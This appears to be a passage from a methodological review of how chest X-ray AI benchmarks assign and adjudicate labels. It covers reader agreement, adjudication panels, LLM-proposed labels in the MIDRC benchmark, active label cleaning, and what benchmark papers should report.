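With only two readers, a majority vote can't settle disagreements. Fytas and colleagues tested several ways of merging two radiologists' labels by measuring agreement with the final labels in their Cambridge study. For atelectasis, kappa was about 0.90 when an image counted as positive if either reader marked it, and 0.21 when both had to. The team therefore used the "either reader" rule on MIMIC-CXR. But the final labels apparently followed the consultant who marked far more atelectasis. If they had followed the other consultant, the stricter rule might have agreed with them better.

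### Google's adjudicated labels

Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, built the best-known adjudicated labels for a public chest dataset, covering pneumothorax, airspace opacity, nodule or mass, and fracture. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, explain that the team chose findings for which a radiograph alone is an important first test. This avoided the hardest labels, because the panel judged whether an opacity was present, not whether the patient had pneumonia.

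Three radiologists reviewed each image and settled disagreements in an anonymous online discussion, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague. The test sets contained 1,818 images from Indian hospitals and 1,962 from ChestX-ray14. Google released its labels for the ChestX-ray14 test images and for 2,412 others used to develop the models. Google Cloud offers expert labels through a request form, but Fytas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that earlier image labels for ChestX-ray14 were no longer public.

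RSNA's *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019) reports that consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after discussion. Some of that gain reflects more accurate readings, since discussion let a reader point out a faint finding that the other two had missed. But the 97% measures how often a panel reached agreement, not how often it was right. Two panels can discuss the same image and reach opposite answers, as Duggan and colleagues' panels did.

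The team then scored its models against the panels' labels.

| Finding | AUROC, Indian hospitals (95% interval) | AUROC, ChestX-ray14 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.96) |
| Airspace opacity | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.93) | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.95) |
| Fracture | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.92) | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.86) |
| Nodule or mass | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.77) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |

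Both columns use the same labeling procedure, but the scores for nodule or mass differ by 0.19. The mix of patients probably explains much of this difference, because Majkowska and colleagues weighted the Indian results to represent an ordinary hospital population. Four radiologists who weren't on the panels also performed differently on the two datasets, detecting about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% in the Indian images. A good reference standard therefore doesn't make scores from two datasets comparable, though testing radiologists on the same images shows how hard each dataset is.

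### Keeping the votes

Adjudication gives a disputed image a single yes-or-no label. Elangovan and colleagues argue that when a third reader settles a disagreement between two others, the result is only one more expert's opinion, because a different third reader might have decided the other way. Researchers can score the disputed images separately if the dataset keeps each reader's vote.

Five readers' votes can identify a doubtful image, but they are only a rough guide to what radiologists in general would say. If three of the five see an enlarged heart, the 95% interval for the share of all similar radiologists who would see one runs from 23% to 88%.

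A panel can also leave an image without a consensus grade. In *Deep Learning to Quantify Pulmonary Edema in Chest Radiographs* (2020), three senior residents graded the severity of edema on 141 images. If only two agreed, an attending radiologist joined them. If the four still had no majority, they discussed the image and voted anonymously, up to three times. Images that still had no majority were labeled "no consensus". This label records disagreement that a forced answer would hide, but researchers who drop those images make the test easier.

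### CT, tissue and follow-up

CT can settle disagreements about chest findings that no panel could settle from a radiograph. For the respiratory outpatients in *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, one of three experienced readers labeled each radiograph with access to the patient's CT scan and medical records. Three chest radiologists decided the unclear cases together. If a patient had several radiographs, the researchers used the one taken closest to the first CT.

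The time between the two images matters more for a pneumothorax or an effusion, which can grow or disappear within days, than for a nodule, which changes little in two weeks. As in the CT studies of pneumonia, patients who have scans may also not represent everyone who has a radiograph.

Lung cancer labels also need a biopsy or a later diagnosis, as in the cancer-confirmed datasets. Pneumonia labels are more reliable if a committee reviews the whole case, as in the Paris study. Because some confirmed cancers and pneumonias are invisible on the radiograph, a benchmark could give each image two labels, one for whether a panel sees the abnormality and one for whether the patient had the disease. The benchmark could then count a model's misses on visible disease separately from its misses on disease that no reader could have seen.

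For cardiomegaly, an explicit measurement rule would help more than using a scan as the reference standard. A benchmark can publish the heart's measured width and let users choose the cut-off, with a separate rule for bedside images.

Giving panels the patient's history is an easier way to add outside information, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Sharma and colleagues found that readers who mentioned the history agreed with the original report more often, by 16 percentage points for pneumothorax. But among readers of the same image, the difference across all findings was only 1.4 points. Readers who mentioned the history agreed with the report more on 29% of those images and less on 27%. Readers who didn't mention the history may still have used it, so the comparison could understate its effect.

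### The MIDRC benchmark

Wei and colleagues tried to save experts time by using language models to generate candidate labels. Their benchmark, released in January 2026, uses radiographs from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US registry. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from 13,735 reports, and a smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to 12 labels. Wei and colleagues then chose 1,000 studies that covered all 12.

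Three of the 17 chest radiologists reviewed each study. They saw the images and the proposed labels, but not the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". They didn't use "Agree Mostly" and "Disagree" consistently, so Wei and colleagues merged them. Only 381 studies had labels that at least two radiologists fully accepted.

The 38% acceptance rate understates how often individual labels were right, because one wrong label was enough to reject a study and studies had 2.2 proposed labels on average. If every label had the same independent chance of being right, and radiologists never rejected a study for a missing label, a 61% chance per label would produce the same rate. That is closer to the result of the Edinburgh audit, in which Rafferty and Rajan found that radiologists accepted about half the labels.

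The final benchmark contains 200 of the 381 accepted studies. Wei and colleagues released 100 and kept the other 100 private so that developers can't train on those. They favored studies with rare or multiple findings, which makes the set harder. But keeping only studies on which the radiologists accepted the report-derived labels removes many cases where the report and the image conflict. A model will probably score higher on this benchmark than it would on all 1,000 studies.

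Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included the radiologist's own vote, which raises kappa considerably. If three people label images by tossing coins, each will match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.50. The last column below gives the kappa three readers would get if they marked each label at random, at the rate in the second column.

| Label | Share positive | Kappa (95% interval) | Kappa from random marking |
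|---|---|---|---|
| Lung mass | 3.3% | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.88) | 0.11 |
| Cardiomegaly | 46.0% | 0.76 (0.73 to 0.79) | 0.50 |
| Pleural effusion | 45.5% | 0.76 (0.73 to 0.78) | 0.50 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.8% | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.86) | 0.07 |
| Interstitial opacity | 23.0% | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) | 0.41 |
| Lung nodule | 4.9% | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 0.16 |
| Airspace opacity | 84.6% | 0.48 (0.44 to 0.52) | 0.34 |

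Cardiomegaly and pneumothorax have almost the same kappa, but agreement on pneumothorax is much further above what random marking would produce. Agreement on airspace opacity is only a little better than random. For the decision to accept or reject a study, kappa is 0.62, which corresponds to about 0.25 between two individual readers.

The cardiomegaly label uses a heart width of half the chest's width as its cut-off. That cut-off is meant for images taken from the back, but only about one in eight of the views listed for the final benchmark was taken that way.

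### Does showing a proposed label inflate agreement?

Wei and colleagues argue that language-model suggestions shouldn't reduce accuracy, because three radiologists still check every study. The radiologists often rejected the suggestions, which partly supports this argument. But seeing the same suggestion can make radiologists agree with each other without making any of them more accurate.

Suppose a finding is present on half the images. Two readers working alone agree with each other on 70% of all the images, and each agrees with the program's suggestion on 70% as well. If each reader now accepts the suggestion without question on a random half of the images, their agreement rises to 77.5% and kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Any error in the suggestion also becomes more likely to remain after the vote.

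The way Wei and colleagues calculated agreement probably adds to this. When a radiologist chose "Agree All", the team recorded the entire proposed list as that radiologist's reading. When a radiologist disagreed, GPT-4o revised the list from the radiologist's notes, but many left no notes, so the team could build a majority list for only 681 of the 1,000 studies. The 381 accepted studies make up 56% of those 681, compared with 38% of the original 1,000, so the kappas by label overrepresent studies on which readers had accepted the suggestions.

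AI suggestions can also change which mistakes readers make. In *Crowdsourcing pneumothorax annotations using machine learning* (2020), radiologists reviewed annotations proposed by an AI model. The method seemed to speed up the work and had relatively high sensitivity, but it reduced specificity. Because pneumothorax is rare, false positives can then make up a large share of the positive labels.

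None of this measures how much the suggestions inflated agreement in the MIDRC benchmark. Wei and colleagues could measure it by having some of the radiologists label a random sample of the studies without suggestions. Until someone does, the kappas are best treated as upper estimates of how well the radiologists would agree without suggestions.

### Checking the most doubtful labels first

Experts can't reread every image in a large dataset, but they can start with the labels most likely to be wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues call their version of this active label cleaning. They train a model on the existing labels, flawed as they are, and give each image a score:

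score = disagreement with the label − the model's own doubt

The first term is the cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no label, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the dataset's label. The second term is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when the model gives each answer a 50% chance. In this invented example, the dataset labels three images "no opacity".

| Model's probability of an opacity | Disagreement | Doubt | Score |
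|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Readers start with the first image because its label looks clearly wrong. They can leave the second for later because it may be ambiguous and could take many readings to settle. For each image, new readers add labels until one answer has a majority. The model can then be retrained on the corrected labels and used to rank the remaining images again.

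In simulations, the method corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as choosing images at random, and about three times as efficiently on the NoisyCXR radiographs. Bernhardt and colleagues had no radiologists reread images for the NoisyCXR test. They simulated the readers from the RSNA pneumonia labels and the confidence recorded with them, so the gain with real readers could differ. Subtracting the model's uncertainty made little difference on the radiographs, and they left this step out of the NoisyCXR test.

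One paper recommends cleaning the test labels before the training labels. To show why, it compares two models on everyday photographs after 40% of the test labels were deliberately made wrong in ways that depended on the image.

| Test labels | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After rechecking 10% of images | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After rechecking 20% of images | 55.9% | 55.3% |
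| All correct | 69.9% | 65.8% |

A developer using the flawed labels would have picked the worse model. Rechecking a fifth of the images was enough to put the better model ahead, but its measured accuracy was still 14 points too low. Correcting the most obvious errors can therefore improve the ranking of models even while their measured accuracy remains unreliable.

The selected images also can't show how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong. In this test, about 87% of the images chosen in the first 10% had wrong labels, more than twice the overall rate. Estimating the overall rate requires a separate random sample.

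The method's main weakness is that it misses errors that follow a consistent pattern. A model that has learned to label air under the skin as "emphysema" will not flag those labels. Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that random selection may work better if more than half of a dataset's labels are wrong. They advise against scoring a model on cleaned labels if the same model was used to choose the images for review.

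Comparing two labelers can catch some labeling errors that an image model would otherwise learn. PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, hosts labels from a project that ran the language model Med-PaLM 2 on selected MIMIC-CXR reports. Three radiologists then reviewed a subset of the cases where the model's labels differed from those of the CheXpert labeler. This focuses their time on reports that one program probably misread, but it misses any error that both programs make.

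For a rare finding, checking only the positive labels may be enough. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, reading each of the 474 images labeled positive for pneumothorax three times would take 1,422 readings, compared with 30,000 for the whole set. If the readers were always right, this would remove all 294 false positives, and the only remaining errors would be the 20 cases the labels missed.

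### What a benchmark paper should report

Most of the problems above would be easier to spot if papers described their labels by finding. For each one, a paper should give:

- The label source, including who or what assigned the label, how many readers there were, and whether they saw a suggestion, a CT scan or the patient's history.
- The report section, if the label comes from a report, since the findings and impression sections often give different labels.
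- The handling of uncertain labels, including blanks.
- The number of positive cases in the test set, and how the researchers selected the images.
- Agreement between readers, with a 95% interval and a note on whether the comparison is with each other or with a majority.

The RSNA pneumonia labels cover 30,000 images from ChestX-ray14. RSNA's *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* reports that half of them were chosen for their pneumonia-like labels, so positives are probably more common than in the full dataset. Bernhardt and colleagues instead describe the images as a random sample. Only 4,527 of the images, or 15%, had three readers.

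A completed row for cardiomegaly in the CheXpert test set could look like this. The catalog entry by Irvin and colleagues describes how the five voters were chosen. The agreement value comes from the vote counts in Elangovan and colleagues' study and is a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that compares more than two readers with each other.

| Finding | Label source | Report section | Uncertain labels | Positive cases | Reader agreement (95% interval) |
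|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Image; majority of five radiologists, picked at random from eight | None | "Likely" counts as positive, "unlikely" as negative | 151 of 500 studies | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.28) |

The same calculation for support devices gives a kappa of 0.71.
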